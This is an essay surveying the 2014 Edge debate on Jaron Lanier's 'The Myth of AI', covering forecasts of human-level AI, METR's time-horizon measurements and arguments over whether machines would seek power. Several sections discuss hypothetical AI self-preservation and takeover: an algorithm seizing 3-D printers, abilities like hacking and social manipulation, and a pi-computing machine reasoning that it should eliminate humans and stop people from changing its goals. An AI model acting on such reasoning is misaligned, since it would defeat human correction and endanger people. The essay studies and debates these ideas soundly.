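# Replies to Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" in Edge's Reality Club

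## Lanier's talk and the invitation to reply

"The Myth of AI" is a talk that the American computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier gave in November 2014, and the debate that followed goes by the same name. The online magazine Edge published the talk on 14 November, and eighteen scientists, writers and technologists replied. Lanier (2014) praised the techniques that people call artificial intelligence but attacked the story that computers are turning into a new form of life that will overtake humanity. What provoked the talk and how Edge asked for replies led much of the debate to focus instead on whether such machines might one day be dangerous.

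### Edge and the Reality Club

John Brockman, a New York literary agent, founded and edited Edge, which grew out of the Reality Club, a discussion group that met from 1981 to 1996. In *About Edge.org*, Brockman recalls gatherings in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and living rooms, where members presented their work expecting the others to challenge it. According to Whole Earth Redux's *Reality as They Made It*, entry was by invitation only. When Brockman moved the group online, he kept the old name for the part of Edge that carries invited replies to a talk or essay. He chose contributors because they had changed how people think about themselves, and Edge did not require them to be specialists in the subject under discussion.

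### The warnings of 2014

When Lanier visited Brockman in San Francisco, he had been thinking about news reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, feared AI. He then talked for an hour without interruption.

Hawking's warning, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, had appeared in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. He wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was later one of the eighteen people to reply to Lanier. They argued that no physical law prevents machines from out-computing the human brain, and that machines cleverer than people could go on improving their own design. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking's more famous remark, that full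 AI "could spell the end of the human race", came in a BBC interview that the World Economic Forum (2014) discussed in December, so Lanier cannot have been answering it.

Musk had been warning about AI all year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* recounts that he told CNBC in June that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and wrote on Twitter in August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he worried about a machine that keeps improving itself while its utility function, the formal statement of what it tries to maximise, is harmful to humanity, as Geier (2014) quotes him in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. Later that month, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he called AI the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported for *Time* in *Elon Musk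 warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

The book Musk was recommending in August was *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in July. In this debate, a superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* uses a phrase similar to "nearly every field" to exclude systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, such as chess programs. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Bostrom connected the two ideas with a comparison to gorillas, which Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats in its summary of the book. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

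### What Lanier objected to

Lanier noticed that people who look forward to machines taking over and people who dread it both believe the same story. He thought the story itself was harmful, and said that AI as a "fake thing" was probably a bigger threat than AI would be if it were real.

Lanier was talking about the present, not claiming that thinking machines are impossible. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blog essay from the same month, grouped him with other sceptics of that autumn and observed that none of them ruled out human-level machines in principle. According to the essay, Lanier had told *Vanity Fair* that humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. He also stressed that nobody should stop studying deep learning or theorem provers. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face-recognition work.

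The first harm on his list is the cycle of overpromising. Someone announces that fully self-driving cars or fully conversational machines are about to arrive. When they don't, funding disappears, and startups and careers end. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Lanier admitted that the complaint was common. He later added that there was reason to expect the cycle to continue, because people infer from accelerating progress that the goal must be close, without knowing how far away it is. Neuroscientists did not know how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts, so nobody could say what fraction of the distance they had covered.

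His second complaint concerns recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films, books or people to date. Lanier said that people like to get along, so they tend to go along with a program's recommendations, especially if they think it is intelligent. His example was Netflix, where he said the recommendations distracted customers from how few films the company then had to stream.

Lanier's argument also raises a problem of evidence. Suppose a service suggests films and bases its next suggestions on records of what its customers watch. After some years, most of the records come from people who were choosing among the service's own suggestions. If many of them watched a film, the records alone cannot show whether they liked it or the service pushed it. Lanier wanted an "observatory" to study people the system had not already influenced. A company can partly achieve this by withholding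 recommendations from a random group of customers and comparing them with the rest. But other companies' systems have already influenced those customers' tastes, which seems to be what Lanier had in mind when he said the problem was too universal to measure. He expected the result to be "a rise of nonsense" rather than Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

The third harm is economic, and Lanier said this is where the matter "becomes serious". For about three decades researchers had looked, without success, for a compact algorithm that could translate between languages with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by collecting a very large number of human translations and matching new text against them phrase by phrase. Because slang and current events change daily, the companies have to gather new examples every day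 from millions of translators, who don't know about it and aren't paid for it. Meanwhile the translators' pay falls. Presenting the service as a freestanding artificial mind hides the fact that it depends on these people.

Lanier anticipated two replies. The first is that new technology always ruins somebody, as the car ruined the makers of buggy whips. Lanier answered that drivers had no use for buggy whips, whereas the translation service still needs translators. The second is that the translators get free services in return. He answered that such benefits come only in the moment, like the fee of a musician who has to play every night, and that wages, savings and property exist because people get ill and the musician then earns nothing.

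The argument is good as long as translation systems need a steady supply of new human work. If a system learned to translate without one, translators would become obsolete after all, like buggy-whip makers, and Lanier would have to argue from how much the system had depended on their past work. He has kept to the broader idea. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, thinks Lanier's ideas have become more prescient with age.

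Lanier tied the three complaints together by comparing belief in AI to organised religion. In his analogy, translators now help "the AI" while the owners of the largest computers take the money, much as workers once built pyramids for a god while a priesthood took the benefit. Not everyone who liked his economic argument accepted the rest. Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself* called the talk provocative but insisted that there was nothing fake about AI as an existential risk.

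### The killer drones

Lanier did address that risk, with a thought experiment. Someone works out how to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of the drones and people start dying at random. In the other, an algorithm takes over 3-D printers and sends out the same drones. Lanier asked whether it matters which of the two happens.

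He thought not, because the trouble comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, here the drone. The AI would be "only ambiguously there and of little importance", and a purely random process that launched enough drones would be just as bad. So a society that wants to be safe has to keep people from doing harm with such devices, which is an uncomfortable political problem. In his view, worrying about algorithms was a way of avoiding that problem. Preventing AI altogether would not remove the drones, and no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run the second version.

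Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, replied in a footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence. The comparison follows Bostrom's reasoning. As Oxford University Press puts it in its description of *Superintelligence*, other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth, but human brains produced bulldozers and knives. On this view, a clever enough controller can get the actuators it lacks.

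The thought experiment is weaker than it looks because Lanier fixed the outcome in advance. Both versions have the same drones and the same killings, so the controller makes no difference. The controller would matter if somebody fought back. If a government locked down every 3-D printer, the random process would stop, and the teenagers might find another weapon, but only one they could think of and afford. A controller that was better at planning than the government might hack other factories, earn money and buy what it needed, or talk people into helping. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* summarise Bostrom's list of abilities that would help an AI take control, which includes hacking, economic productivity and social manipulation. Lanier's second version already includes a step of this kind, because the algorithm has to take over the printers before it has any drones.

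One problem with Muehlhauser's comparison is that intelligence has not reliably brought power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made this point three weeks before Lanier's talk appeared. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) observed that brains grew far more in the long run-up to humans than in the last step, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. MIRI replied to Davis too, objecting in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never said intelligence could bring omnipotence. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the elephant comparison. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued over a related case in the comments. One held that people of 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to people today,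 and credited the difference to accumulated culture. Another replied that Stone Age humans had nonetheless spread across the planet, while chimpanzees had not.

So humans probably needed hands and a great deal of inherited knowledge, as well as intelligence, to become dominant, and their dominance cannot prove that intelligence alone is enough. This doesn't support Lanier's argument either, because a machine could learn from the human record and get people to do physical work by paying or deceiving them.

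The drone argument still holds as advice about drones. Davis, who did think a general AI potentially dangerous, similarly advised leaving power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well, and guarding them against sabotage by AI much as they are already guarded against sabotage by humans. Such controls are worth having whether the threat comes from people or from AI. Lanier went further and said that paying attention to the algorithm was "totally misdirected", which doesn't follow. The algorithm mattered even for weapons that already seemed close in 2014. The treaty that Hawking and his co-authors mentioned would ban weapons that choose their own targets, so it would regulate an actuator joined to a certain kind of program. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff, who arrived at Brockman's as Lanier was leaving, had published a front-page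 article on such weapons two days before Edge published the talk.

### The invitation and the people who accepted it

Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece", and described the topic as very broad. His introduction hardly mentioned what Lanier had said about translators or Netflix. It began with Musk and Hawking, then covered Markoff's article and older warnings by the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy, and ended with Bostrom's question of whether artificial agents would save or destroy us. Anyone who read the introduction first would have thought the question was whether AI is dangerous, and the 500-word limit left room for about one answer.

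The replies seem to have gone that way. Muehlhauser thought the conversation was partly about Bostrom's book and partly about Musk and Hawking, and the passages he quoted from four respondents are all about the prospects or dangers of smarter machines. But he was looking for misconceptions about AI risk, so he would have passed over paragraphs on other subjects, such as translators' pay. He also suspected that some of the participants had not had time to read *Superintelligence*, though Brockman's terms did not require them to.

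The eighteen came from these fields:

| Field | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and robotics | Rodney Brooks, Stuart Russell |
| Physics | Neil Gershenfeld, Lawrence Krauss, Lee Smolin |
| Biology and genetics | George Church, Stuart Kauffman |
| Psychology and neuroscience | Steven Pinker, Robert Provine |
| Economics | Sendhil Mullainathan |
| History of technology, journalism and popular science | George Dyson, Kevin Kelly, Pamela McCorduck, Michael Shermer |
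| Software and technology business | Peter Diamandis, Kai Krause, Nathan Myhrvold |
| Music and investment | D.A. Wallach |

Only Brooks and Russell were AI researchers by profession. Brooks had spent his career building robots, and Russell had co-written a widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. McCorduck knew the field well as its historian, and several of the others had worked with computers for decades. But Edge chose people for the reach of their ideas, and most of the eighteen were commenting from outside the field. Neither Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI was among the eighteen, so Muehlhauser published his objections on MIRI's website.

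## Replies that doubted human-level AI was near

Rodney Brooks argued against alarm about AI three days before Edge published Lanier's talk. His essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), first appeared on the website of Rethink Robotics, a company he had founded, and Robohub also published it. His reply to Lanier was a separate piece but probably gave the same estimate. Stuart Russell, answering on Edge, attributed to Brooks the view that the necessary breakthroughs were centuries away, and Brooks also used the word "centuries" in the essay.

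### Brooks on machines that want things

Brooks thought people had mistaken rapid progress in machine learning, which is only one part of intelligence, for progress towards a machine with intentions. By 2014 a program could learn to pick out cats in videos, but it didn't know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It couldn't explain how it identified them or work out what would follow if it were wrong, and it had no goals. Brooks argued that an AI that set out to harm people would need everything this program lacked, as well as enough insight into human beings to outwit them and hands or tools good enough to beat them.

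Brooks illustrated the gap with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner sold by his earlier company, iRobot. It goes out on a schedule, backs away from stairs and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in the airflow. Brooks thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. Yet it treats people like any other obstacle, and it has no knowledge of houses or of any connection between people and dirt. According to Brooks, nobody was really trying to give such a robot the knowledge of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, but no AI system had yet gained even a simple understanding of the world from it.

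Brooks argued that faster computers would not close the gap by themselves. People had been flying winged machines for over a century before researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT got one to land on a branch, which birds do all the time. They did it by working out the mathematics of how a wing stalls, and faster computers only gave them better tools. Brooks thought a machine with real intentions would take harder innovations than that and, "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

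Two months later, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) explained why people make the mistake, though he was answering Edge's annual question, not Lanier. A person who says that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby, and would know where to hold the bottle to feed it. The best image-labelling programs of 2014 could produce the same caption but do neither. Brooks thought that a grotesque collage of baby parts might fool them. He wrote that inferring general competence from this single performance was like seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives.

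This is a good warning, but it doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and many forecasters had put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will happen, but still told everybody to relax. Sotala commented that the study doesn't justify confidence in either direction, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015) quotes him with approval. It also reverses the flight comparison, arguing that somebody in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts could reasonably have doubted that a flying machine would appear within sixty years, but had no grounds for being confident that it was centuries off.

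MIRI had the stronger argument. The list of things machines couldn't do in 2014 shows that work remained, but Brooks could not conclude that it would take "centuries" without knowing how long each item would take. About one of them, giving deep learning a consistent sense of spatial structure, he admitted in 2015 that "we really have no idea how hard it will be".

### Moore's law and the missing ruler

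In a reply quoted by MIRI, the physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled by people who worried about a coming AI, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If they had no other argument, Smolin was right to be puzzled, because a fast computer would still need a program for human-level AI, and nobody knew how to write one.

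The technology writer Kevin Kelly said in his reply, reposted on The Technium as *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, that he had asked AI researchers for better evidence than Moore's law that AI's performance was growing exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in inputs, such as processors and training data, but not in output, partly because "there is no metric for intelligence". Benchmarks existed for particular skills like speech recognition, but those scores were only slowly approaching zero errors. Kelly allowed that AI's usefulness might be growing exponentially, just as electricity became far more useful in the twentieth century because people found more things to plug in, although the electricity itself did not improve at the same rate. He concluded that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, and that people therefore had decades to correct it.

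The conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody can measure progress, nobody can know that growth isn't exponential either. Error rates are an especially bad guide. If a speech recogniser gets 16% of words wrong, then 8% a year later, then 4%, then 2%, the yearly gain shrinks from eight percentage points to two. A graph of the scores flattens out, even though the program has halved its errors every year. Steady progress would also take decades only if the goal is far enough away. Lanier's complaint that the enthusiasts didn't know how far they had to go applies to Kelly too.

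Luke Muehlhauser, replying for MIRI, conceded that some parts of AI had progressed rapidly and others had not, and that progress in most of them, unlike in computer chess, was hard to measure. His case for concern did not depend on exponential progress or on human-level AI arriving soon. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming that nothing massively disrupted science. "Human-level" here meant able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both thought that later years deserved more probability than the survey gave them.

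The futurist Ray Kurzweil did make the argument Smolin complained about. He reasoned from exponential trends and expected human-level AI by about 2029. But Bostrom, whose book had set off the debate, didn't argue that way.

Muehlhauser thought human-level AI was far off but was already worried in 2014, because making it safe looked harder than managing climate change and would need several decades of preparation, and only a handful of people were working on it. MIRI added that learning general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI was 250 years away. This argument for starting early works only if people can do useful safety research on machines whose design they don't know. As a precedent, MIRI cited cryptography, where researchers were preparing for quantum computers well ahead of time. But those researchers knew which calculations a quantum computer would speed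 up, while nobody in 2014 knew anything so definite about a future general AI. This seems a better objection to MIRI than any based on Moore's law.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, also took part in the Edge exchange. A little over two years later, Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, argued more broadly for patience, citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and AI's gradual development. He thought there was plenty of time to build in fail-safes. In a longer article for his magazine, he listed earlier warnings, including those about nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes and pandemics. But predictions of human extinction will always have a recorded success rate of zero, because no one would survive to record a correct one. A warning can also be right about a danger and wrong about its size, as the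 2020 pandemic showed. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that Shermer's points had little to do with the problems AI safety researchers study. The many failed predictions are still a reason to ask what makes a new one different.

### Miracles and moonshine

Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the phrase "miracle of understanding", which Russell borrowed in his own reply to describe the insight that makes an apparently impossible technology possible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, warned that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell wrote that the wait between the expert's denial and the miracle may sometimes last hours rather than centuries.

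He added that none of this proves AI will end the world. The story does show that deep knowledge of a field doesn't tell an expert how far off a breakthrough is. Rutherford understood the atom about as well as anybody alive, but he couldn't allow for an idea that nobody had had yet. An expert who says a breakthrough is "centuries" away may simply not see how to achieve it.

However, the hours in Russell's story separate Rutherford's denial from Szilard's idea, not from a working reactor. Szilard knew of no element that would keep the reaction going, and his 1934 patent application mostly described processes that would not have worked. Nobody discovered fission until late 1938. Wattenberg (1993) recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining uranium pile nine years after Rutherford's remark. The reactor therefore took years rather than hours,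 though still far less time than "centuries".

The story also can't show how often experts are wrong in this way. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay about two later writers who used the same example, objects that people who tell such stories have usually gone looking for failures, and could find a few whether experts were right 1% of the time or 99%. Rutherford's remark also helped to cause its own refutation, because it irritated Szilard into looking for a way to release nuclear energy. One commenter replied that this makes forecasting look even less reliable, which is fair, but it is no reason to expect a breakthrough after every denial. In Armstrong and Sotala's sample, the only systematic one in the debate, the usual mistake was to expect AI too early.

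The essay's other nuclear example may be more useful. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The AI scientists in Muehlhauser's survey gave human-level AI a ten percent chance of arriving by 2024, and some of them might well have called that remote too. Brooks gave no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much he disagreed with them about the next few decades.

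### A measure that doubles

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since produced something like what Kelly asked for. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, its "time horizon" is one hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of nearly two hours. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period and about every 131 days since 2023. At the slower rate, the horizon becomes three to four times as long in a year, and at the faster rate, almost seven times as long.

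Even people who follow the numbers closely have been too cautious. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough.

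The doubling in METR's time horizon is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the metric Kelly found missing was one of intelligence, and time horizons are measured in hours of human work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the exponential trend depends partly on the choice of unit.

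Progress also depends on the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on some tasks, but models did worse on those that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics.

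The companies that build the models don't have a standard measure of intelligence either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. He finds it an excellent research tool, but it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds later. In Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

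Kelly was right that no single scale measures intelligence, but this has turned out to be much less reassuring than he thought. An AI doesn't have to double on a general scale of intelligence to become able to do a day's programming.

Brooks and Smolin were right that faster chips would not be enough. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, though computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. New ideas came much faster than Brooks expected, and computing power also did more than he expected. According to GeekWire, Myhrvold recalled in March 2025 that a small group at OpenAI and Microsoft had believed "a crazy proposition", that billions of dollars' worth of computing would get them there. People had tried the same thing many times since the 1960s without success.

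### The timetables now

Mathematics is a hard case for Brooks. He had complained in 2015 that a chess program can't give a reason for a move, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options, but a proof consists of reasons. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three over a sign error. A program that does this has a good deal of competence in mathematics, beyond a single impressive performance. Brooks's distinction between performance and competence still helps to explain how models can be so good at proofs and so poor at designing an evaluation that METR would want to use. His timetable has held up worse. A model that completes a twelve-hour software task has to pursue a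 goal through many steps, which is far more than the Roomba could do, whether or not it counts as intention in his sense.

Brooks made dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has publicly marked them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him. By the middle of the year he had decided to drop the old tables, because few of the predicted dates remained and many things had gone in directions that nobody foresaw (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). His five newest predictions, repeated in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), run only to the start of 2036, so they can't settle a claim about centuries.

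Myhrvold's estimate is much shorter. In March 2025 he said human-level AI was three to five miracles away, according to GeekWire. He described one as the ability to create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it. He said it could happen tomorrow or take another ten years. His description leaves plenty of room for argument about whether a given proof or program contains a new concept.

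Kelly ended his reply by predicting that AI "will remain a myth" even when everyone uses it all day, because people use "AI" for whatever machines can't yet do and will rename each success as machine learning or something else. People have instead come to use the term more broadly. At the same event, Myhrvold, who also writes cookbooks, said that he used AI for recipes and described a statistical analysis of more than a thousand chocolate chip cookie recipes. Kelly's observation now fits "artificial general intelligence" better, since people still argue about what would count.

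Current forecasts vary widely, but often give much closer dates than those of 2014. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate published by Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Both dates are earlier than the survey's 2050, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom had thought too early. Muehlhauser wanted several decades to prepare. Erdil's date would allow 26 years from 2014, and Patel's would allow 16.

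## Replies that doubted machines would seek power or resist correction

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, supposed for the sake of argument that people had already built robots of superhuman intelligence. In the part of his reply that MIRI quotes, he asked why such robots would want to depose their masters, massacre bystanders or take over the world. Unlike Brooks, who thought machines had no intentions at all, Pinker accepted that they could have goals but saw no reason why power should be one of them.

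### Pinker on intelligence and goals

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use new means to reach a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, he argued, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He traced the ambitions of despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. Machines have no such ancestry, so in his view people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence.

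In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker responded to a common analogy that a supersmart AI might treat us as humans have treated less intelligent animals, which they exterminated, and as technologically advanced societies have treated others, which they enslaved. He answered that reasoning in human brains comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition, and that an engineer who builds a reasoning machine doesn't have to include those goals.

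The argument that goals are separate from intelligence shows that an intelligent machine need not seek power. It doesn't show what goals any particular machine will have, and it implies that a machine won't become considerate just by becoming more intelligent.

### Kelly on correcting machines

Kelly first argued that slow progress would leave decades for correcting AI. In the rest of his reply, on The Technium, he called bad decisions by AI "an engineering problem". So far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its makers regretted, and when one did, they would change its algorithms. He expected machines, like people, to make mistakes, even big ones, but he thought people would keep correcting the machines with the whole world watching. He expected most of the friction to come from people disagreeing about which decisions are good.

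Kelly understood the great fear to be that AIs would win our confidence and then lock us out, which he found very hard to imagine. He thought engineers were unlikely to build a program that nobody could alter, since even a bad actor would have no use for one. An AI might one day make itself unalterable, but it might just as well let anybody change it, or decide to merge with human will. He also couldn't see what an AI would gain by locking us out, though he offered a fairly good answer a few sentences later. He observed that hardly anyone except "a few yogis" can rewrite the core code of their own mind, and suggested that evolution made minds this way because easy reprogramming is a disadvantage. AIs, he wrote, might need "the same self-protection".

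Kelly's last point was that machines which take over human tasks need to be taught ethics and common sense, and would be scary without them even if they were not very smart. He saw this as an opportunity, because people would have to work out what they believe and why in order to teach a machine. Human drivers have no better rule than driverless cars for choosing between hitting a child and hitting a group of adults, he argued, and soldiers' criteria for whom to shoot are vague and inconsistent. He hoped that teaching machines would make people better, as raising children sometimes does.

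### The machine that computes pi

Muehlhauser was glad to find Pinker agreeing with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He had never expected megalomaniac machines, an idea he called anthropomorphism. His worry came instead from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and keeping its goals unchanged. For example, people who clear a forest where gorillas live usually want the land and have nothing against the gorillas.

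In MIRI's reply, Muehlhauser gives the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Even if it doesn't enjoy power, it has a reason to turn everything it can get into computers, because more computers give more digits. It also has a reason to get rid of humans, because they might switch it off, or build nuclear bombs or a rival AI.

The example depends on the words "as many as possible". Suppose the machine expects to compute one trillion digits if it stays obedient, a hundred trillion if it takes over all the world's computers, and none if it tries and fails. Trying is then worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1%. Now suppose its goal is only the first trillion digits. Bostrom points out in his book that even this machine could never be completely certain it had succeeded, and could always use more hardware to check. But if it is already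 99.9% sure of finishing correctly without a takeover, and a failed takeover would prevent it from finishing, a takeover would need a more than 99.9% chance of success to be worthwhile. A limited goal therefore makes attempting a takeover much less attractive, at least as long as the machine can reach the goal by permitted means.

The machine must also be able to plan. An ordinary program that prints digits of pi has no representation of the person who might turn it off, so it can't have a reason to stop them. The machine also needs enough power to act. Otherwise resisting people will look hopeless, and its best way to get more digits may be to ask for a larger computer. Pinker made this point about power in 2019, writing that without human cooperation, an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because somebody would have to build its processors and keep them running.

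Muehlhauser used the same reasoning to answer Kelly's question about what an AI gains by locking people out. An AI that currently aims to compute digits of pi will compute fewer of them if somebody changes its goal to computing the square root of two, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It doesn't require the unalterable program that Kelly found impractical, because the AI would still have reason to improve its own code. It would just try to keep other people from changing its goals, unless it trusted them to serve those goals better than it could.

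He also had a counterexample to Kelly's claim that no AI had made a decision its makers regretted. Automated trading algorithms had nearly bankrupted Knight Capital before any human could react. These programs were simple by the standards of the debate and did not resist correction, so the case doesn't answer Kelly's doubts about lockouts, but it weakens his confidence in fixing things afterwards. People can change an algorithm after a bad decision only if they notice in time and the damage is small enough to survive.

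### Russell and the missing objectives

After Muehlhauser had published, Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that the danger lies in machines whose objectives don't match human values. Muehlhauser then added a note that the reply echoed some of his own points. Russell explained the argument more fully in a conversation with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Engineers usually build a machine to optimise an objective they have written down. If they leave out something people care about, the machine will tend to push that thing to an extreme, because doing so helps it meet the objective.

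Suppose a program divides a hundred units of water among a power station, a town and a wetland. If its objective includes only electricity, the station gets all the water. If its designers add the town to the objective, the program may give sixty units to the station and forty to the town. The wetland still gets nothing, because every unit sent there would lower the score.

Pinker thought that stories about machines with a single goal were self-refuting. He argued that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that engineers also give it brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. He agreed that an extremely powerful optimiser with one goal would be a menace, but called such a machine self-evidently unintelligent. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a thousand goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and the designers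 will have left things out of it. His example was the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to list, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker's other safeguard was testing. Russell recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuits. He argued that testing a very powerful AI would be much harder, because people would have to simulate the ways it could use the world. Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had said that one would have to be extremely stupid to deploy an incorrect objective on a global scale. When Russell asked about Facebook's programs for maximising clicks, LeCun said the company had dropped that objective years before because it was the incorrect one.

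A deeper difficulty for Pinker is that his reply to Lanier undercuts an argument he made in 2019. He wrote then that intelligence includes the ability to work out what a speaker intends, so a really intelligent machine would not flood a town because someone had told it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. But his reply to Lanier depended on separating intelligence from goals. If the two are separate, a machine could understand perfectly what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

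His argument about survival was stronger. He disputed the claim that any machine with a goal must protect itself, saying that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet and that a bee dies when it stings. The phone is weak evidence because it can't plan. The bee, which gives up its life for the colony, is a better example. But its sacrifice is consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats survival as a means that an agent should give up whenever dying serves its goal better.

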